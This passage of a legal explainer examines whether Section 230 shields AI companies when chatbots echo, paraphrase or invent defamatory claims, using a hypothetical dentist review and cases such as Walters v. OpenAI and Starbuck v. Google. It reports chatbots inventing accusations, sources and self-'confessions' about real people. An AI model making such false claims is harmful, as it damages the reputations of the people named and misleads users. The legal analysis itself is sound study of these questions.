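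In *U.S. v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the Second Circuit still used the material contribution test but applied it generously to the plaintiff. EZ Lynk ran a system that let drivers install software that defeated their cars' emission controls. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with the software's creators to test it before the system launched. The court held that this could be a material contribution even though other companies wrote the software. Goldman worries that the reasoning could reach any app store, because app stores routinely work with app developers.

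Other courts still protect companies that have considerable control over their services. In *Gibralter v. DMS Flowers* (2025), a federal court in California held that the platform Teleflora did not become a provider of florists' content by supervising, monitoring and profiting from their online shops.

Goldman's survey also includes two Missouri cases about reposts. After a shooting, an account on X wrongly identified a man in a photograph as the attacker and an illegal immigrant. Two state senators reposted the message with their own comments about immigration, and the man's side sued both for portraying him in a false light. The court allowed both suits to continue because Section 230 did not cover the senators' own words. Goldman agrees about Section 230 but thinks that one of the comments, a call to close the border, was not false or misleading in itself. A company that puts its own heading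 above Ana's quoted review could also face the argument that Section 230 does not cover the heading.

### The 2026 ruling on early appeals

Even a company with a strong Section 230 defence may have to spend years fighting a lawsuit if the trial judge rejects the defence at the start. The Ninth Circuit made this more likely on 10 August 2026, when it held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued.

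The case comes from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour and expose young people to harm. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims but allowed others to proceed. Meta appealed immediately.

In federal court, a party normally has to wait until the trial court has finished with a case before appealing. A few rulings can be appealed earlier because an appeals court could not effectively correct them later. These include rulings that deny a right to avoid trial altogether, since a trial would destroy that right. The panel treated Section 230 as a defence to liability, which an appeals court can still protect by overturning the final judgment, so it dismissed Meta's appeal.

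Meta pointed to section 230(e)(3), which provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (full opinion on FindLaw), the panel treated this as a rule about when federal law overrides state law, and added that Congress uses clear words when it wants to protect a defendant from trial. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016.

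Companies can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a claim at the outset, and the test for deciding whose information it is has not changed. But if the judge refuses, the company will now usually have to exchange evidence with the plaintiff, and perhaps go through a trial, before it can appeal. It can ask the judge for permission to appeal early, but the judge denied Meta's request to do so for an earlier ruling in the same litigation.

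In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a post for the digital rights organisation EFF, Cope (2026) argues that legal costs will push services to remove lawful posts whenever somebody threatens to sue, and that small websites would suffer most. Cope also criticises the panel for not discussing the statement in *Roommates.com* that Section 230 should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles". The panel acknowledged that earlier opinions had used the word "immunity" loosely, but none had decided whether a company could appeal immediately.

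EPIC, a privacy organisation that supported the plaintiffs, defends the usual rule, arguing that separate appeals at every stage would make lawsuits longer and more expensive. That is a serious concern for someone like Dr. Reed, who has less money than the company.

The ruling could matter more for AI echoes than for ordinary user posts. When somebody sues over a post, the judge can often see from the complaint that a user wrote every word. If Dr. Reed sues over a paraphrase in a federal court in California, the complaint may contain only the chatbot's answer, so the judge may not be able to tell whether Ana or the system removed "I heard". The judge could then let the case continue until the company produces Ana's original review and a record of what the system retrieved. The company could not appeal that decision as of right, even if the records later showed that the system had copied her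 exactly.

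## Does Section 230 cover AI output built from user input?

Section 230 probably covers an AI system's exact copy of a user's words, but probably not a false claim the system invents. Paraphrases fall between the two, and no court appears to have decided whether the statute protects them. In February, Baughman wrote in *Defamation by chatbot* (2026) that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output. In August, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell, still listed AI summaries among the features on which courts had yet to rule.

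### The argument for immunity

An AI company that repeats a user's accusation could argue for immunity in four steps:

1. The user provided the information.
2. The output is the same information in substance.
3. The system processed the information neutrally and did nothing to make it unlawful.
4. The lawsuit treats the company as the publisher or speaker of the information.

The company needs all four. The first three together show that the information came from "another information content provider", as the statute requires. The table applies them to the dentist example.

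| Output | Did a user provide it? | Is it the same in substance? | Was the processing neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: quotes Ana to herself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: polishes her rumour into a review | Yes, the rumour | Only if the edits keep it a rumour | Yes for grammar, doubtful for new claims |
| C: drops "I heard" | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| D: adds a disciplinary record | No | No | No, because the system added the record |
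| E: repeats her review to Ben | Yes | Yes for an exact quotation | Probably, although the system chose the review |

The argument is strongest for output A and weakest for output D, where it fails at the first step.

A defamation suit over any of the five outputs would meet the fourth step. Many people who sue AI companies avoid this step by bringing other claims. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that courts have mostly handled chatbot cases under the ordinary law of negligence, product liability and defamation, without discussing Section 230. Dr. Reed could try the same by alleging that the company carelessly designed a summariser that removes hedges. But if the harm comes from what patients read about Dr. Reed, a court may still treat the claim as defamation.

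### Did the user provide the information?

Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, made the fullest case for immunity in a 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She argued that the user is the information content provider because ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that its output consists entirely of material other people had put on the web. When a reader asked about answers that combine old ideas in new ways, Miers replied that her stronger argument was the first, that the user's query creates the content.

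That argument works better for echoes than for chatbot output in general. Ana typed the accusation, so she provided it in the ordinary sense. For output D, however, she typed only the message that prompted the answer. If prompting an answer meant providing everything in it, a patient who asked an innocent question about Dr. Reed would be the provider of any false record the system returned.

Miers was responding to Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, who had argued that Section 230 does not protect ChatGPT because it helps to create its output. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, made a similar argument to the US Senate, saying that the company shares responsibility for what the model produces because it selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the parameters under which it runs. This is persuasive when the model composes an answer. When output A returns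 Ana's own sentence, though, the accusation came from Ana, and the company's training explains only how the system came to copy it.

Former Representative Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have also suggested that it does not protect generative AI. Cox told The Washington Post in 2023 that a company loses the defence if it contributed to creating or developing the disputed content, Reason reports. During the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether the statute applies to such systems. These informed opinions carry some weight but do not bind courts. Cox was also describing content that ChatGPT "creates", which leaves open whether a quotation counts as created content.

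Miers has since changed her mind. She told Reason that chatbots generate speech expressing their developers' editorial framing, so the companies at least partly create that speech and fall outside Section 230. She now favours a new immunity written for generative AI. She also finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. That would describe someone who tricks a chatbot into publishing an accusation, but not Ana, who made an ordinary request.

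In the same article, Elizabeth Nolan Brown doubts that Section 230 should protect AI companies in most cases but opposes excluding them altogether. She would let courts consider the user's request, the company's safeguards and the type of application. When an AI system repeats or paraphrases a user's accusation, the request would often matter most because it contains the accusation.

### Is the output the same information?

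The second step depends on what counts as "information". If Ana's information is the accusation that Dr. Reed reuses needles, a faithful paraphrase is still her information, but if it is her exact wording, every paraphrase is new information. The material contribution test supports the first reading, because it allows edits that do not contribute to what makes a message unlawful.

Several commentators distinguish quoting from composing. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma says that immunity often still applies when an AI system extracts quotes or snippets, as a search engine does. She thinks a chatbot's personalised answer looks far more like the company's own speech. Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability. They think the answer depends on a system's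 technical design, so they analyse quote-only systems separately from those that retrieve documents or learn from human feedback.

A chatbot that quotes Ana exactly is hard to place on this scale. The sentence looks like a quotation from a search engine, but the model generated it one token at a time. A court that focuses on how the sentence was generated could call it new, while a court that compares it with Ana's message would find no difference. Comparing the text seems the better approach, because the material contribution test concerns what made the statement unlawful, and an exact copy adds nothing to that.

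EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (February 2026) argues that Section 230 would protect a company whose AI system gathers existing information as a search engine does, even if the result is defamatory, because someone has already published the content elsewhere on the internet. In EFF's view, the law would not protect a company whose system fabricates harmful content, and blends of user input and AI writing are a grey area.

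Under EFF's approach, Section 230 would cover output A, because a user generated the harmful content, and an exact quotation in output E. It would not cover the disciplinary record in output D. Outputs B and C fall in the grey area. A paraphrase in output E is harder to classify than EFF's reasoning suggests. Ana's review was already online, but if it said "I heard" and the summary leaves that out, the summary makes a more certain claim that nobody had published before.

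AI companies may also argue that everything a model produces is a remix of other people's words. Baughman reports Volokh's reply that people also speak by rearranging words and patterns they have met before, and the law still holds them responsible for defamatory sentences. Baughman adds that the remix argument should fail when the plaintiff can prove that the false claim existed nowhere before the chatbot made it. That test would defeat the argument for output D but not for Ana's rumour, which existed before the system repeated it.

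### Was the processing neutral?

In 2023, Miers compared ChatGPT to the open-ended "Additional Comments" box on Roommates.com. The comparison suits output A, but in output B the system rewrites what the user put in, which a comment box does not do.

Miers also relied on decisions about search engines. In *Obado v. Magedson*, a man complained that search results and suggested search terms connected his name with the word "criminal". The court protected the search engines because their software used neutral and objective criteria to display what others had published. That reasoning supports protecting a chatbot that finds and quotes Ana's review, but it is weaker support for protecting one that writes its own account of what reviewers think. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* explains that a developer can argue that it only supplies the machinery, while critics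 point out that the system selects what is relevant, writes new text and sometimes distorts the original.

Using AI does not by itself make the processing less neutral. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), one of the decisions in Crowell's survey, a federal court in California held that a website could use generative AI to moderate content without losing Section 230 protection. What the company tells the system to do matters more. A company that told its chatbot to press users for accusations against named dentists would have a weak claim to neutrality, even if the chatbot later quoted those users exactly. Crowell advises companies to avoid prompts, rewrites and default settings that steer output according to its content.

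Output E raises another problem because the system selected Ana's review to show Ben. Most courts have treated selecting and recommending users' posts as protected. However, in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to protect TikTok after its software recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. A New York appeals court rejected that approach in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), warning that it would expose platforms to almost unlimited liability for what users post. An AI company could argue that *Anderson* is different because Ben asked about Dr. Reed, so the chatbot was more like a search engine than a feed that selects what to show next.

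### Would immunity leave anyone to sue?

A common objection to immunity is that it would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Volokh warned in 2023 that immunity for a chatbot's libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone", and Baughman makes the same point. When Section 230 protects a website from a suit over a user's post, the victim can still try to sue the person who wrote it, but a claim that a chatbot makes up has no human author.

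The objection is convincing for output D. No person said that Dr. Reed had a disciplinary record, so if the company is immune, Dr. Reed has no claim against Ana or against anyone who read the answer and kept it private.

It fails when a user supplied the falsehood and published it. Dr. Reed can sue Ana over the review she posted, and Ana's liability may extend to foreseeable repetition, such as output E. Immunity for an exact quotation would leave Dr. Reed in the same position as anyone else defamed by a stranger on a website, a result Congress accepted for ordinary posts.

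In some cases, immunity could still leave Dr. Reed with no one to sue, even though a human wrote the sentence. If Ana typed the rumour into a private conversation, she communicated it only to software and may not have published it to any person. If the company then showed her words to Ben, Section 230 could protect it. The reasoning in *Batzel* might deny the company immunity, though, because Ana never offered those words for publication.

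Paraphrases can divide responsibility in a similar way. Suppose Ana's review introduces an accusation against Dr. Reed with "I heard", and a summary states it as fact. Ana could argue that she only reported a rumour, and the company could claim immunity for its summary. Dr. Reed might then lose against both. This gives courts a reason to deny immunity for the added certainty, even if they grant it for the rumour.

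### Rulings on AI advertising tools

The closest court decisions concern Meta's advertising tools for Facebook and Instagram. Advertisers supply words and pictures, and Meta's software rearranges or rewrites them.

In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook ads in which scammers falsely showed him endorsing cryptocurrency investments. Meta argued that the scammers alone had created the ads. Forrest alleged that Meta determined what the finished ads looked like and that its AI tools adjusted them to attract more responses. According to Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a federal trial court in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the parties disputed the facts about Meta's role.

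The same court reached a similar result on 24 March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. Scammers had used advertisements for investment groups to persuade people to buy shares in a Chinese education company, and the shares became nearly worthless. At least 86 versions of the advertisements featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known market analyst. The investors alleged that the scammers had used three Meta tools:

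- **Flexible Format** selects which of the images and other content to show, and chooses the layout.
- **Dynamic Creative** mixes and matches the pictures, text and other parts of an advertisement.
- **Advantage+ Creative** uses generative AI to alter images and write new versions of the text.

Chief Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if these allegations were true. He described an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement aimed at people "interested in making 10% weekly returns". Some results repeated that phrase, while others had new lines, such as "Break the cycle and start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration to produce such language but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

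This reasoning would count against the company if its system turned Ana's rumour into "I was shocked to see Dr. Reed reuse a needle", because the system would have written the false eyewitness account, even though Ana supplied the idea. The reasoning would apply much less strongly if the system only repeated her sentence. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says the decision may deny protection to new text but not to verbatim copies of what a user provided.

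*Bouck* did not settle whether a company can lose protection just by rearranging an advertiser's own material. Seeborg relied mainly on the AI-written text and images, but he also described *Forrest* as accepting that a company can lose immunity by adjusting an advertisement's appearance to attract attention. If other courts took that literally, an AI company could lose protection for an exact quotation because its software displayed it prominently.

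A second decision by Seeborg on the same day makes that less likely. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, other victims of a similar scam argued that Meta's software had shown the fraudulent advertisements to more people. Seeborg dismissed their claims under Section 230 because the scammers alone had written the false endorsements and Meta's distribution tools were content-neutral. The two rulings suggest that a company keeps its protection when it spreads a user's falsehood and may lose it when its software writes a new one.

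Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that, because software had reviewed the advertisements, it did not know what they contained. He reasoned that Meta had chosen to use software and that even a quick look would have raised suspicion. If other judges agreed, an AI company that lost its immunity might also find it harder to deny knowing what its system had repeated. In his post, Goldman criticises this part of the ruling as too superficial about when a machine "knows" something. Seeborg's reasoning is also of limited help to Dr. Reed, because nobody can tell from a review alone whether a dentist reuses needles.

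*Bouck* has limited authority. As Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out, Seeborg had to accept the investors' allegations as true, and the decision does not bind other courts. The investors also lost in June, when Seeborg ruled that if Meta had helped to make the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the investors from bringing it under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason in July. That statute would not affect Dr. Reed, but because of it, no court will decide in these cases how much of the advertisements Meta's tools actually wrote.

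Chatbot cases have produced less guidance partly because defendants have not always relied on Section 230. A researcher who worked on a lawsuit against Character.AI, which offers chatbot characters, told Nolan that the company had not raised it. That may be changing, since the California Assembly's *CA AR117*, a resolution critical of the statute, says that technology companies have begun to claim Section 230 immunity in court for their chatbots' output.

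### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered several proposals to settle whether Section 230 covers AI output, and most would remove protection from exact quotations as well as invented accusations.

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced *S. 1993*, the first prominent bill on this question. It would have removed a service's Section 230 immunity if the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. It would have kept the separate protection for removing offensive material in good faith.

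The bill would have applied even when a chatbot repeated a user's words verbatim. It defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text" and other media, but did not require a particular output to be new. Dr. Reed could have sued a chatbot company for quoting Ana's review, but not an ordinary search engine for displaying the same words. A website that hosted a review Ana had written with another company's chatbot would apparently have kept its immunity, because the website had not used or provided the AI.

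The word "use" could also have affected services that use generative AI to organise people's posts. At a panel discussion that Hiroki describes, Miers warned that a blanket exclusion for AI could apply to ranking, sorting and editing other people's content. Under the 2023 wording, a website that used a language model to sort reviews might have lost protection for a review it displayed unchanged.

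In late 2023, Hawley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) describes a letter in which groups including EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the bill threatened free expression, content moderation and innovation. The bill died when that Congress ended.

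Representatives Jake Auchincloss and Celeste Maloy took a different approach in December 2025. Their *Deepfake Liability Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would change the definition of an information content provider by adding "including through solicitation, encouragement, or the use of a generative model" after the words "creation or development". Rep. Auchincloss's office (2025) says this would clarify that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content.

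It is less clear whether the new definition would cover an exact quotation. Dr. Reed could argue that the company's use of a generative model to produce the sentence is enough. The company could answer that the added words only describe ways of creating or developing information, and that copying Ana's sentence does neither. That answer would be much weaker for a paraphrase.

The Deepfake Liability Act would also require companies to have a reasonable process for dealing with cyberstalking and sexual images shared without consent in order to keep their immunity. Under the bill's wording, a company without such a process appears to lose immunity for every kind of claim. If courts read it that way, Dr. Reed could defeat the company's defence without showing that AI had changed anything in Ana's review. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee.

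Other proposals would repeal Section 230. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which ten senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would do so two years after becoming law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *PROTECT Act* (2026) would also repeal it. Either bill would remove the defence for all five outputs, but Dr. Reed would still have to prove defamation under the ordinary rules. In mid-2026, a California Assembly analysis described a proposal to end Section 230 over two years as still pending.

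Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of the Trump America AI Act, released in March 2026, would repeal Section 230 and create new claims against AI developers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), people could sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty when an AI system causes harm, including injury to reputation. Strict liability does not require fault, so Dr. Reed could have a claim over even an accurate quotation. The First Amendment would probably bar that claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Gertz* that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault.

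Congress was still debating AI liability in the autumn of 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported in November that senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill. None of the proposals to change Section 230 appears to have become law by early December, and any not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

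Congress could instead protect echoes expressly. American Action Forum describes a possible law under which AI companies would not be liable for content that users direct their models to generate. It would clearly cover output A. Whether it covered output E would depend on which user counted, because Ben asked the question but Ana wrote the accusation. The law could also protect too much, since a user who asked for "a shocking review of Dr. Reed" would arguably have directed the system to invent the details.

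EFF would leave the matter to the courts, because it thinks Congress would struggle to write a law that protected users' rights before judges had worked through real cases. Carson instead wants Congress to exclude generative AI from Section 230 before a court extends the immunity to it, because an early decision, *Zeran*, shaped the law for decades. He accepts that websites may keep their protection when they merely host posts that users made with AI.

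## What have US courts held in defamation suits over chatbot statements?

No US court appears to have held an AI company liable for defamation over something its chatbot wrote. In May 2025, OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first such case that a court decided on the evidence. In 2026, judges in Delaware and Illinois let suits against Google continue but did not decide whether Google was liable.

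These suits concern statements that an AI system allegedly invented, like the disciplinary record in output D. They are still relevant to echoes because the companies' defences depend heavily on what the user typed and what they already knew.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State on 3 May 2023 over his office's investigations of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun news website and sat on SAF's board, had already seen a press release about the suit when he asked ChatGPT to summarise it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account of the chat:

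1. Riehl pasted sections of SAF's court complaint into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. The summary was accurate.
2. He started a new conversation and entered a link to the complaint. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet access and could not read documents.
3. He entered the link again. This time ChatGPT produced a summary about embezzlement by an unnamed SAF treasurer. It did not mention the attorney general.
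4. He asked once more whether ChatGPT could read the link. It answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host.
5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT produced one.

Only the first answer paraphrased text the user had supplied. The model had the text of the complaint in its context window and summarised it correctly, and nobody sued over that summary. In the second conversation, the model had only a web address that it could not open.

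Walters had never been SAF's treasurer, and Riehl, a friend of his, knew that. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. The next day, Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts, but ChatGPT did not repeat the error.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit in a short order that gave no reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). After the parties had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial because the undisputed facts leave nothing for a jury to decide. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), lists three grounds for the ruling.

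In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's output that way. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended before SAF sued, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that output could be wrong. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman also reads the order as holding that the output had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

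Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault, because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in its position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not rebut this. His lawyer argued instead that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Judge Cason replied that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters was also a public figure on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice, and he had not proved even negligence.

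**Damages.** Walters admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to reveal much about when AI companies might be liable. He points out that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, nobody could win this kind of suit. He also worries about judging negligence by industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets that practice and will probably always meet it.

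The ruling on meaning might not apply to an inaccurate summary of a pasted document. If ChatGPT had added Walters to its summary of the text Riehl pasted, its lack of internet access and its knowledge cutoff would have been irrelevant, because it already had the text. People also have more reason to trust a summary of a document they have just supplied. OpenAI could still have relied on its general disclaimers and Riehl's own knowledge, but a user who had not read the document would have lacked that knowledge.

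### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that its AI tools had allegedly made about him since August. Nine were accusations of sexual misconduct, some involving minors. Four were claims that he was at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others were claims that he had a criminal record, had an ex-wife who does not in fact exist, and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that the AI tools invented all of these claims and the sources they cited, and Google does not contend that any of the claims are true.

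Many of the statements were only reports that somebody had accused Starbuck. Under the republication rule, attributing the accusations to others would not excuse Google, even if the accusers existed.

Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the suit, and Judge Adams refused on 24 July 2026. Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that:

- anyone else had received the statements;
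- Google had acted with actual malice;
- he had suffered the kind of harm that Tennessee law requires.

Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question. Google did not rely on Section 230 in the motion, and OpenAI had not relied on it either when it sought summary judgment in *Walters*.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Delaware courts also apply a lower standard than federal courts, asking only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Adams relied on this standard throughout the opinion.

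**Recipients.** Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received the statements, and that two people had approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He also alleged that the AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to rely on a system that, by his own account, routinely produced falsehoods. Adams accepted the allegation for the time being because Google's AI might keep track of its users. That seems unlikely, because a language model has no memory of its other conversations. Unless Google had connected it to usage records, the number was probably made up too.

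Google argued that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the answers. Adams declined to consider the warnings yet, because nothing in the record showed what they said or which of the alleged readers had seen them. *Walters* did not help Google, because Cason had ruled after the parties gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the accusation, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory, so Riehl's disbelief would not have decided the case there.

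Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume that a defamatory statement caused damage, but its courts accept evidence of emotional distress. Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family because of the accusations, so the claim could continue under either state's law.

Under the ruling, a plaintiff in Delaware can get past a motion to dismiss without the recipients' names or copies of the disclaimers. Starbuck may still lose. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two people who approached him would probably have to testify, and that identifying them could be a problem. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, but he lost once the court looked at the evidence.

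Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements by its chatbot, including a claim that he took part in the Capitol riot. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether Meta was liable.

### Suits over Google's AI Overviews

Two other suits concern AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows with its search results. These summaries can reach people who never chose to use a chatbot.

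In *Keene v. Google*, the author James Keene alleges that an Overview said he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say this. Another Overview allegedly said that he had murdered three women. In a January brief described in Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google argued that ordinary users would not take the Overviews as fact because disclaimers accompany them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September and treated the presence of any disclaimer as a disputed fact. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that the false statements had continued into late September. Google had not yet responded when Bot Mutiny reported on the filing the next day.

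The alleged statement referred to Wikipedia, so it appeared to repeat what someone else had written. If Keene is right about the article, Google could not attribute the accusation to the people who wrote that article.

The second suit, brought by Wolf River Electric against Google, involves a stronger claim of financial harm. The Minnesota solar contractor noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The attorney general had never sued the company. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that Wolf River alleges none of the websites Google linked to contained the accusation.

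Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court. In January 2026, a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed the deadline for moving it (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026)). Wolf River had sent a letter claiming more than $24 million in damages, and the judge held that this had put Google on notice that the case could go to federal court (Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026)). The ruling concerned only which court should hear the case. If Wolf River can prove what its customers said, it will have evidence that readers believed the output and acted on it, which Walters lacked.

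### Disclaimers and readers who know better

The defence that worked in *Walters* is weaker when the user supplied the falsehood. Riehl had the real court complaint and knew that the accusation was wrong, but Ana has only a rumour, which she may believe. If the chatbot quotes the rumour back to her in output A, the company cannot argue that she knew it was false. It can argue that the answer told her nothing new, but that argument is about the harm the answer caused, not its meaning.

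A disclaimer on the chatbot's screen is of little use for output B, because it does not appear beside the review that Ana posts. Patients who read the review see an accusation that appears to come from another patient. OpenAI's terms told users to check output before relying on it, so the company could argue that Ana should have checked the draft. That argument may shift some blame to Ana, but it does not show that readers would doubt the review.

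In *Walters*, users saw an on-screen warning that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The warning covered the error that occurred, and when Riehl checked the answer, he found that it was false. Ben would also see the disclaimer in output E, but a warning about the software's mistakes does not cover the possibility that the reviewer was wrong. If he follows the link to Ana's review, he will find that the chatbot quoted the accusation correctly, and he might then trust the accusation more.

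A more specific warning, such as "One anonymous reviewer says she heard this, and nobody has confirmed it", might help by showing Ben how little evidence there is. Under the republication rule, however, such wording does not usually protect the company, and it would be odd if a general disclaimer at the bottom of the screen protected a company more than a specific one in the answer. Cason avoided this problem because the output in *Walters* came with unusual signs that it was wrong, including ChatGPT's statement that it could not read the document.

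### Leading questions and induced errors

AI companies also argue that a user caused the error. In *Walters*, OpenAI emphasised that Riehl kept asking for a summary after ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link. In *Starbuck*, Google suggested that "manipulative inputs" had produced some of the chatbot's statements about itself. Neither court held that a user's prompting is a separate defence. In *Walters*, the chat history helped show that a reasonable reader would have doubted the answer. In *Starbuck*, Adams refused to assume at such an early stage that anyone had manipulated the system.

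The company has better evidence that the user caused the output when the user supplied the accusation. Riehl entered a link and some short questions, while Ana typed the damaging sentence herself. This helps the company argue under Section 230 that somebody else provided the information. It would be a strong answer if Ana complained about seeing her own words, but the person suing is Dr. Reed, who did not ask for anything. Under the republication rule, a newspaper that prints a reader's letter cannot escape liability by showing that the reader asked it to print the letter.

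The argument is weakest for output E, because Ana supplied the accusation and Ben received it. If Ben asked, "Is Dr. Reed a good dentist?", he did nothing to induce an answer about needles. If he asked, "Why does Dr. Reed reuse needles?", he had already heard the rumour, and the company could argue that its answer did little additional harm, unless the system added a new claim, such as that Dr. Reed does it to save money.

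A user may also hide the prompt that led to the answer. Suppose someone tells a chatbot to write that Dr. Reed reuses needles, then posts a screenshot of only the answer. Readers may think the system found the accusation on its own. The person who posted the screenshot is the obvious defendant.

The same problem affects a chatbot's apparent confessions. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had admitted to having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. The court's opinion does not describe the prompt behind this answer. If a user had first accused Google of designing the system that way, the "admission" might only have repeated the accusation. Adams allowed Starbuck to rely on it for now, reasoning that the AI might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. This assumption is generous, because a language model can produce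 a fluent account of its developer's motives without having any information about them. The answer is therefore weak evidence unless documents or witnesses support it.

### Whose state of mind counts?

Actual malice normally depends on whether the writer knew or suspected that a statement was false. No employee writes a chatbot's answer, so a plaintiff has to show that someone at the company knew or suspected it was false.

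In *Walters*, OpenAI argued that a plaintiff must identify particular people in the company who acted with actual malice. No one at OpenAI had drafted or reviewed the output, or knew about it before Walters sued. A footnote added that Walters was therefore "highly unlikely" to meet the standard for a computer's output. If courts accepted this argument for every generated statement, public figures would find it harder to sue an AI company than a newspaper, which has a writer and an editor who can testify. Judge Cason did not need to adopt such a broad rule, because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer would probably be false.

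The Delaware Superior Court also requires a plaintiff to connect actual malice to the people responsible for a publication. Adams noted that there was little case law on how this rule applies to AI, and that teams create and manage such systems. Google argued that Starbuck had sent his complaints to its lawyers, not to the engineers who could correct the system. Adams was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the AI's statements. Under this approach, the court looks for people who could have stopped the output, since nobody wrote it.

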